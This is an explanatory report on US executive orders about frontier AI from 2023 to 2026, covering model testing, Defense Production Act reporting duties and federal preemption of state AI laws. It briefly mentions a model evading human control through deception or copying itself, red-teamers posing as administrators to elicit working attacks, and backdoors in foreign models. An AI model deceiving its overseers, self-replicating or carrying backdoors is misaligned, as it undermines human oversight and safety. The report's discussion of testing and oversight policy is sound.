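# US executive orders on frontier AI: model testing and state law, 2023 to 2026

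## Executive orders, preemption and model testing: the basics

The United States has no comprehensive law on AI. Since October 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have dealt with AI largely through executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies, and through voluntary agreements with companies. Most of this activity concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. The disputes are over who should test these models and whether states may regulate the companies that build them.

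State legislatures have moved faster than Congress on AI. *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (Slaughter and May, 2026) cites lawyers at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, who said that legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI-related bills by July 2026. Trump has tried to curb state AI laws since December 2025. How far he can go depends on what a president may order and when federal law overrides state law. The argument over testing is hard to follow because people use the word for several different activities.

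### What an executive order can do

Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines an executive order, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue one. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer for members of Congress, traces the practice to George Washington, who asked the heads of departments for "a clear account" of their affairs. The key question in a dispute is where an order gets its legal force. It can come from the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution, which mainly concern the running of the executive branch, the armed forces and foreign relations, or from a power that Congress has given the president by statute.

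A president can direct federal staff by executive order, but only Congress can change a statute or create a federal crime. In Executive Order 14434, of September 2026, Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports, which the executive branch controls. He could not change the definition of AI in a statute, so he asked his science adviser to draft language for Congress, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. In Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, he directed the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) points out that prosecutors must rely on existing statutes.

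A president generally needs a statute to bind a private company. The main one for AI is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require information and production from industry for national defence. Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic. He declared in an order that meat and poultry met the Act's criteria, and delegated his powers over them to the Secretary of Agriculture. Biden used the Act in October 2023 to require developers of very large AI models to report to the government.

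The Supreme Court set the limit on executive orders in 1952, when *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* struck down Harry Truman's order to seize most of the country's steel mills ahead of a strike. The Court held that neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress authorised the seizure. Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied him the power, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

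The rule applies to federal grants, for example. Trump had ordered agencies to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration officers. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that order unconstitutional because the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, and Congress had not let the executive add the condition. The ruling is relevant to Trump's December 2025 order, which made part of the federal broadband grants to states conditional on their AI laws. A court would ask whether Congress allowed such a condition when it created the grants.

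Challengers can also sue the officials who carry out an order instead of contesting the order itself. The Supreme Court has held that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which people use to contest agency decisions, but the agencies that carry out his orders are. An order that leads to no agency action may therefore never come before a judge.

Executive orders do not expire when a president leaves office, but the next president can revoke them with another order, without asking Congress. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post notices that employees need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. The Congressional Research Service, in *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, ranked orders among the most expedient tools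 a new president has for changing policy. Trump revoked Biden's AI order less than fifteen months after it was issued.

Congress can also nullify an order that rests on power it delegated, or write the order into a statute, which makes it much harder to undo. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill to cancel one of Trump's orders would still need his signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

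### When federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even where state law conflicts with it. For example, suppose a state requires the developer of any frontier model to publish its safety test results ten days before release. This rule is hypothetical, but some real state laws resemble it.

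Congress could override the ten-day rule by enacting a law that expressly bars states from regulating the testing of AI models. Lawyers call this express preemption, and its reach depends on the law's wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) gives the example of a boat safety statute that barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" of their own on the subject. In 2002 the Supreme Court read those words to cover statutes and regulations but not lawsuits under the common law, the law that judges make case by case. An AI statute with the same wording would override the ten-day rule, but a person harmed by a model might still be able to sue the developer in state court.

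Even where Congress has written no such clause, a state rule falls if it conflicts with federal law. If a federal statute forbade developers to publish test results before release, to keep software flaws from attackers, no developer could obey both that statute and a state rule requiring publication. The Supreme Court has given the example of a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on selling those with less than 8%, which together would leave no avocado that could lawfully be sold in that state. The state could not defend its rule by arguing that developers were free to keep their models off the market, because the Court has found compliance "impossible" even where a company could have avoided the conflict by not selling its product.

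Conflict preemption also overrides some state rules that a company could obey while complying with federal law. If Congress set up confidential reporting to a federal agency so that developers would be frank about their models' failures, a judge might hold that a state law requiring them to publish those failures obstructed that purpose. Lawyers call this obstacle preemption, and it gives judges more latitude because they have to decide what Congress was trying to achieve. Justice Clarence Thomas has rejected the Supreme Court's approach to it as inconsistent with the Constitution.

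Field preemption is the broadest form. Courts find it where Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room, or where the federal interest is dominant. Even state rules that complement the federal ones are then preempted. Nuclear safety is such a field, but courts are wary of defining fields broadly. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that blocked new nuclear plants until the state was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because the state's concern was economic rather than radiation safety. If Congress created a federal licensing system for frontier models, and a court decided that the system occupied the field of model safety, the ten-day rule would be preempted, but a state law on data centres' electricity use would probably survive.

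When a federal statute's effect on state law is unclear, courts have often presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". The Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause.

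Congress also decides how much state law to preempt. A federal floor overrides weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in place, while a federal ceiling overrides the stricter ones. If Congress required publication at least five days before release as a floor, the invented state could keep its ten-day rule, but a neighbour's two-day rule would be preempted. If the five days were a ceiling, the ten-day rule would be void and no state could require more than five. Federal law on electronic payments is a floor, because it allows state laws that give consumers greater protection. Federal car safety law is both a floor and a ceiling, because where a federal standard exists, a state's own standard for the same aspect of performance must be identical. People who agree that the country needs "a national standard" for AI may therefore disagree about whether it should be a floor or a ceiling.

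The general arguments for and against broad preemption are older than AI. Supporters cite the burden of overlapping rules on businesses that sell nationwide and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents want room for states to experiment, think state governments are more answerable to citizens, and value state courts because injured people can get compensation there when federal regulators have missed something.

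Every form of preemption described here starts from a federal statute or from a regulation that an agency issued under power from Congress, and an executive order alone is neither. A Better Balance, in *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), stressed that an order must be "valid" to preempt anything, which means it must rest on a statute or Article II, and that a federal agency likewise "literally has no power to act" against state law until Congress confers it. The Supreme Court applied this principle even in foreign affairs, where presidents have the most latitude. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it found that a memorandum in which George W. Bush sought to have state courts give effect to a judgment of the International Court of Justice had no legal force, because Bush could not identify any power that authorized it.

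Congress has passed no statute that lets a president suspend state AI laws. The hypothetical ten-day rule would therefore still have bound developers after Trump signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He could, however, direct federal lawyers and agencies to work against such rules, in the hope that a court, a regulator with the necessary power or Congress would remove them.

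### Four activities that people call testing

Before releasing a model that is good at finding flaws in software, a developer will normally have staff or paid contractors red-team it, which means deliberately trying to make it do harm or fail. A tester might pose as a network administrator to get the model to write a working attack. The developer can examine the model at every stage of its making, with its safeguards on or off, while outsiders seldom get as much access. But the developer also chooses the tests and has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

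In a pre-deployment evaluation, an outside body tests a model before its release. In the United States this is usually the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. Its staff may well red-team the model too, so pre-deployment evaluation and red-teaming overlap in method, but the testers do not work for the company. How much they learn depends on how many days they get and whether they have access to the version without safeguards.

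A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and governments have begun to use benchmarks to sort models into classes. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency determines whether a model's cyber capabilities pass a threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". The benchmarking process is classified, but in a hypothetical test with a threshold of 60 tasks out of 100, a model that solved 70 would be covered. The score measures what the model can do, so passing the threshold is not a failure. Red-teaming separately tests whether the model will refuse to help a criminal.

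An independent audit concerns the company more than the model. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety policy, including whether the red team had the time it was due, whether anyone acted on its findings, and who approved the release. A company with a dangerous model could therefore pass an audit by fully following a weak policy, and an auditor may find a company at fault even if its model never hurt anyone.

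### Training compute

All of these activities need a rule about which models they apply to, and the commonest rule has been a count of training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For language models a common rule of thumb puts the count at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: about two to run the model forward and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a little over the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ that Biden set in 2023. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation.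 If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 50,000 chips would need 28 days at full speed, and longer in practice because chips spend time waiting for data.

Lawmakers like to base thresholds on training compute for practical reasons. Developers know roughly how much they will use in advance, because they have to secure the chips, so a legal duty can apply before there is a model to test. Compute is easy to calculate, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. Compute also roughly tracks capability. For over a decade, models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more.

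The exceptions have become important, though. Engineers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, and a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one. Companies have also made large gains by letting models compute for longer when answering questions, which the training count leaves out. A threshold set in 2023 therefore covers more and more ordinary models as chips get cheaper, and can still miss an efficient one that is dangerous. This is part of the case for sorting models by tested capability, as Trump did in June 2026, although a model has to be built before its capability can be tested.

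### The orders by date

In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described Executive Order 14409 as the latest in a series on AI and cybersecurity. Trump has since signed one more order on AI. The main ones are:

- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- 23 January 2025: Executive Order 14179, Trump's order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
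- December 2025 (published on the 16th): Executive Order 14365, Trump's order against state AI laws.
- 2 June 2026: Executive Order 14409, Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity, with a voluntary framework for access to models before release.
- 29 September 2026: Executive Order 14434, in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump's order on what federal agencies call AI.

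## The October 2023 order: developers must report their safety tests

Biden's October 2023 order built on voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House that July. The companies promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the parameters a model has learned, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, pointed out that they were unenforceable and let companies decide what to share and when.

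On 30 October 2023 Biden moved to make some of this sharing compulsory with Executive Order 14110. The order runs to almost 20,000 words, and Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, counted 136 tasks in it, including 17 reports and 11 proposed regulations. Chilson was testifying against the order to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours lighter regulation of technology. Most of the tasks fell to federal agencies. In section 4.2, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting duties on frontier developers.

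### Who had to report, and what

In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the official text, Biden gave the Secretary 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that it intended to. Each company had to tell the federal government about:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
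- who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them;
- how its models had performed in red-team tests, and what it had done to make them safer.

Any person or organization that acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. Developers had to report "on an ongoing basis", but Biden set no interval, so Commerce had to choose one.

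Biden defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by what it could do. It had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, and it had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

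Nobody can test a model for these abilities before it exists, so Biden told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for the reporting requirement and supplied compute thresholds to apply until it did.

The order is less clear about whether companies had to run any tests. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write red-teaming guidance, and companies were to report results from tests based on it. Until the guidance existed, they had to report "any red-team testing" they had already conducted on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would have had no result to report. But twenty state attorneys general,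 in a letter that Chilson quoted, read the order as requiring companies to "conduct various tests based on federal regulations".

Developers did not need the government's approval to release a model. If a developer's red team had found that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer would have had to report the result and what it had done in response, but it could have released the model the next day. Section 4.2 set no pass mark or waiting period and gave Commerce no power to stop a release. Biden also asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend, within 180 days, how the government might regulate the training and release of models that could help with such weapons, including by requiring safety evaluations.

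### Which models crossed the threshold

The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but it was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins. These models are usually much smaller than language models, so almost all of them would have fallen below the general threshold. In June 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale reported about 10²⁴ operations for its protein model ESM3, ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one.

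Developers of the best-known models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

Leaked accounts of GPT-4's training describe about 25,000 chips running for some 95 days at about a third of their peak speed, which was about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. This gives roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the estimate by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-4, the most capable model on the market when Biden signed the order, therefore used about a fifth of the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024.

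In September 2024, Commerce conceded that the threshold was higher than the compute of "all or virtually all models in use", citing Epoch's data (Federal Register, 2024). It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters.

Because the duty also covered planned training, a company could owe reports before it had built any model above the threshold. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI did most of the training for Grok-3 while the order was in force, but released the model in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order. Epoch estimates that the training took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations, about four times the threshold.

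The threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data centre, with network links of more than 100 gigabits a second. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, put the speed of one H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, at 1,979 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would need about 50,500 chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's figure assumes the chip can skip multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity that doubles its nominal speed. Without sparsity, a cluster would need about 101,000 chips. The order does not specify whether to count sparsity.

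A cluster at the threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. Smaller clusters could also train a reportable model if they ran longer. The 50,000-chip cluster in the previous section's example was half the reportable size, so its developer would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

### The Defense Production Act argument

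Biden cited the Defense Production Act as the authority for these duties but did not specify which part. The Commerce Department later relied on section 705, which covers information gathering. Lawfare, a national security law publication, distinguishes this section from Title I, the Act's "core compulsion power", which the government typically uses to make manufacturers fill its contracts first. Biden did not order any company to build a model or supply one to the government.

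Commerce set out its legal reasoning in September 2024, with its proposed rule on reporting. It can be put in five steps:

1. The Act lets the president act to keep American industry able to supply the national defence, which Congress has defined to include energy, homeland security and space as well as military production.
2. Section 705 lets him obtain information from any person as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, including for studies of what industry can supply.
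3. An earlier executive order delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).
4. Makers of military equipment, sensors and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and will need the most capable ones to keep up with foreign competitors.
5. The government must therefore know who is building such models, and whether they are reliable, secure and open to dangerous uses.

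Commerce gave a separate reason for collecting each kind of information. It said it needed companies' training plans to decide whether to stimulate development of more models. It needed test results because an unreliable model in a weapon or vehicle could cause a fatal accident, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces relied on. Reports of dangerous capabilities would help it decide whether to invest in defences against adversaries who used the models. The link to defence production is weakest for these reports, since they mostly concern what other people might do with a model, while the Defense Production Act is about what American industry can supply.

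Republicans attacked the legal basis almost immediately. In December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said Biden was inconsistent because he had invoked the Act for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). At a House hearing a few months later, a member from South Carolina called the reporting duty "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", arguing that there was no war and that AI was not a temporary emergency.

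Chilson made the fullest version of the argument at the same hearing. He said Congress wrote the Act during the Korean War to spur production in emergencies, and section 705 had mostly been used to assess whether industry could meet defence needs. He argued that Biden's order would produce no additional AI and would, if anything, discourage production by placing new burdens on companies that trained the largest models. He also argued that lawmaking belongs to Congress, which had 78 AI bills before it, and that a passing reference to the Act could not justify regulating in its place. He saw no emergency, since the United States already led in AI and the order set no end point for the supposed emergency.

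Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, gave the main reply. He wrote that nothing in the Act limits it to increasing defence production or prevents surveys under section 705 from continuing indefinitely. Presidents of both parties had used it for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, and blocking takeovers that would have given Chinese companies stakes in American semiconductor firms. BIS had already assessed the AI industry once, in 1994. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024), an earlier memo, had listed the Act among the "particularly promising" existing powers for overseeing AI.

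Bullock accepted that this use of the power was new, because earlier assessments had described an industry at a single point in time, while Commerce now wanted regular reports with no end date. Concern about the power dated back to at least 1992, when George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act and said that using section 705 to collect such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of Americans in business. Bullock thought critics could reasonably call the reporting duty bad policy but would struggle to show that it was unlawful.

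The wording of the statute supports Bullock on whether an emergency is needed, because the passage of section 705 that Commerce relied on does not require one. The objection about scope is stronger. A judge could accept that Commerce may study the AI industry and still doubt that the study can cover safety tests of a commercial chatbot that no defence contractor uses. No court decided the question. Bullock expected that only a company subject to the rule could sue, and none did.

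For cloud computing, Biden relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In other parts of section 4.2, he told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. In a message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, he tied the rules to a previously declared national emergency over cyberattacks. Chilson's complaint that there was no emergency was therefore harder to make against this part of the order.

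### The survey, the guidance and the AI Safety Institute

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Commerce Department's BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, had spoken of the plan at a Stanford event, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Politico reported that month that the tech lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were trying to undo the reporting requirement, in an article preserved in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). The Act bars officials from disclosing the survey answers unless the president finds that keeping them secret would harm the national defence, so the public cannot tell how much the government learned.

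Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for a British summit on AI safety, announced the US AI Safety Institute. Biden's order does not mention the institute. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST, and it took on much of the testing work that the order had assigned to NIST.

The institute published draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. It advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk before release using methods such as red-teaming, and protect the weights from theft. The institute issued a second draft in January 2025 but had not finished the guidance when Trump revoked the order, so companies never had a final federal standard for the tests they were supposed to report.

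Such guidance is voluntary, but Chilson warned that it could become binding in practice. If a company claimed to follow NIST's guidance and did not, the Federal Trade Commission could accuse it of deceiving consumers. A court might also treat the guidance as the standard of care in a lawsuit over harm from a model. Supporters could see this as an advantage, since it would give companies a reason to follow the guidance without a new law.

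In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not require anyone to publish test results and left out other frontier developers. But they allowed government staff to test models themselves, whereas under section 4.2 the government received only the company's account of its own tests. The agreements also applied regardless of training compute. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings.

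### The proposed quarterly rule

The January 2024 survey was a single request, so BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 to make reporting regular. Any company that planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations in the next six months would have had to notify BIS by email on a quarterly date. For example, a company that expected to start a run in September would have had to give notice by 15 April. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company that stopped such work would still have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. Bullock noted that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply.

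BIS kept the general threshold but changed the others, as its notice shows:

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations a second, links above 100 gigabits a second, in one data centre | More than 10²⁰ operations a second without sparsity, links above 300 gigabits a second, in any number of data centres |

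The change to the cluster rule closed a gap in Biden's interim definition, which would have let an owner split a cluster between two linked sites and report neither. BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, and that training would include later fine-tuning as well as the first long run.

BIS estimated that reporting would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, that would be about 330 hours each, which is small for developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training. But BIS could ask about any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", so the real burden would have depended on what officials asked.

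The companies' comments were milder than the tech lobby's earlier opposition. Anthropic asked for reports every six months instead of every quarter, more time to answer, changes to some definitions and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. According to Bullock, no leading developer objected to mandatory reporting as such, probably because they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected to mandatory reporting itself, arguing that an emergency statute should not be used this way outside an emergency.

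Bullock thought the open-ended questions were one of the rule's strengths, because BIS could change them as models improved and its staff learned what to ask. OpenAI's request would have made BIS's demands more predictable but removed much of this flexibility. The comment period ended on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule settling the matter when Biden left office.

### State law

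Biden did not use the order to limit state AI laws. It has no preemption clause, and he did not tell federal lawyers to challenge state rules or agencies to withhold grants from states that passed them. States appear in it as partners or recipients of advice. For example, he asked the Attorney General to consider training state and local prosecutors to investigate discrimination by automated systems. He also asked the Secretary of Agriculture to issue guidance to states that use algorithms to administer benefits.

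BIS took a similar view of its proposed rule, certifying that it had no "federalism implications". A final rule, unlike the order itself, might still have led to a claim of obstacle preemption against any state that required developers to publish the test results they gave BIS in confidence.

### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, with Executive Order 14148. This ended the instruction to Commerce to require reports, which the proposed rule was meant to carry out. No company ever had to file a quarterly report. Bullock had written in October 2024 that reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped the rule.

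Some of the work did not depend on the order. Commerce had created the AI Safety Institute itself, so the revocation did not close it. The institute continued under its new name, CAISI. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not end with the order, and NIST's finished documents remained available to any company. California and New York later adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in their own laws.

Section 705 remains part of the Defense Production Act, which Congress has renewed many times, so a later president could try to collect the same information again. Biden's use of the Act has already come up in a dispute between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic. Lawfare argued that this precedent made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the Act does not cover AI at all, although a demand under Title I would raise different legal questions.

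## The 2025 reversal: testing by agreement

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, a two-page order published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made keeping and extending America's "global AI dominance" federal policy, citing national security, competitiveness and "human flourishing". The order contains nothing on model testing or state AI laws.

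Much of the order is about undoing Biden's work. Trump told his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order and identify any that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant any exemptions they could in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

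The reviewers had a lot of discretion. Officials who thought federal testing slowed American companies could call it an obstacle to dominance, while those worried about attackers using AI could defend it as national security, which was also part of the stated policy. The AI Safety Institute's future depended on which view prevailed.

Trump also gave the same advisers 180 days to write an action plan for AI, and the White House asked the public what to put in it.

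### What the companies asked for

The request for comments ran from 6 February to 15 March 2025. In April the White House (2025) announced that it had published more than 10,000 comments. The exact number was 10,068 after a federal research office removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted the government to be able to test frontier models. OpenAI and Google also asked for preemption of state laws, but Anthropic did not raise the subject.

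OpenAI (2025) proposed that developers work with the Commerce Department "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". This work would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities and include testing on secure federal premises. In return, participating companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year. Its example of an unwelcome state rule was California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed.

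Only participating companies would have received the relief from state rules, which would have given developers a strong incentive to join a nominally voluntary federal testing programme. Fortune (2025) noted that most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, had already committed to much the same testing under Biden, so OpenAI was largely offering what it had already promised in exchange for something new. Fortune also wrote that OpenAI did not want federal legislation, but OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so the trade would have required legislation.

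In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google urged the administration to support federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, and called this "properly a federal prerogative". It did not tie preemption to testing, but it wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations in areas where the government has unique expertise, such as nuclear and biological weapons.

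Google also proposed that each developer's home government should do the testing and that other countries should accept the results, which it called "test once, run everywhere". A developer that had cooperated with American tests could then sell its model in a partner country without being tested again there. Evaluation by the Commerce Department would therefore have helped developers sell abroad, even if no American law required it.

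Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on its agreements with developers. It wanted NIST to develop a protocol for systematically testing powerful models, with secure computers for classified tests and staff who understood both AI and national security. It also went further than the other two on mandatory testing, arguing that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical risks to national security, the government should require developers to test for them. The government first needed the capacity to produce and weigh such evidence, and Anthropic presented voluntary testing as a way to build that capacity.

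Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, was getting better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development, a finding it had validated in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. It also reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the questioner was clearly malicious. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but it acknowledged that R1 did not have capabilities directly relevant to national security and said the concern was future models released on the open internet.

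Civil society groups also commented, and published summaries differ in how they describe the comments overall. Just Security, a law and policy journal, covered submissions from companies, business associations and research groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Center for a New American Security. It listed federal preemption of state AI laws among the themes on which the submissions converged. Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan* reported that commenters from the public, private and nonprofit sectors generally wanted the plan to put risk management and human rights first. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was blunter than any of the three developers. Its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) called today's AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable".

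### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan recommends actions to federal agencies but has no legal force of its own, so each agency needs existing powers to carry out its part. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, includes the text in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

On testing, the administration reasoned that because American companies lead the field, the risks in their models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. It therefore wanted CAISI, as the AI Safety Institute was now called, to evaluate frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI was to do this "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with other agencies that had the relevant expertise. The administration also wanted CAISI to:

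- look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' models used in the American economy;
- study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate;
- help write guidelines that federal agencies could use for their own evaluations.

None of this obliges a developer to submit a model. The closest the administration came to requiring it was to suggest that regulators, over time, "explore the use of evaluations" when applying existing law to AI. The law firm Steptoe noted that CAISI cannot issue regulations, but that its findings could lead other regulators to do so if the findings exposed risks those regulators had the power to address.

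Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, put the section on national security evaluations first among the plan's promising parts but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Anthropic also welcomed the testing provisions, many of which matched its submission, but wanted standards for what developers must disclose. The administration had adopted Anthropic's proposals for federal testing capacity but left out the idea of a future duty to test.

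In its passage on state law, the administration wrote that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but added in the same sentence that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". It defined neither term. It recommended that agencies with discretionary funding for AI consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money, and limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness" of the award.

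Read narrowly, the recommendation would affect few grants. Suppose an agency funds AI tutoring in schools. A state ban on AI tutors would make the grant less effective there. If a state only required frontier developers to publish their safety tests ten days before release, its schools could use the tutors just as well, and the agency would have no obvious reason to withhold the money. But the phrase "regulatory climate" can also be read broadly, which would let an agency count any AI law against a state, whatever the grant was for.

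CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, interpreted the plan as using federal funds to discourage state regulation. Earlier that July the Senate had removed a moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, so a funding condition was one of the few tools the administration had left. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Construction Dive, a trade publication, that it was too early to judge the effect because nobody knew how agencies would apply the conditions. Trump was more specific in December 2025, when he ordered a condition on part of the BEAD broadband grants.

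### A test for "woke AI"

On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He told agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and to write those principles into contracts. A vendor that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal.

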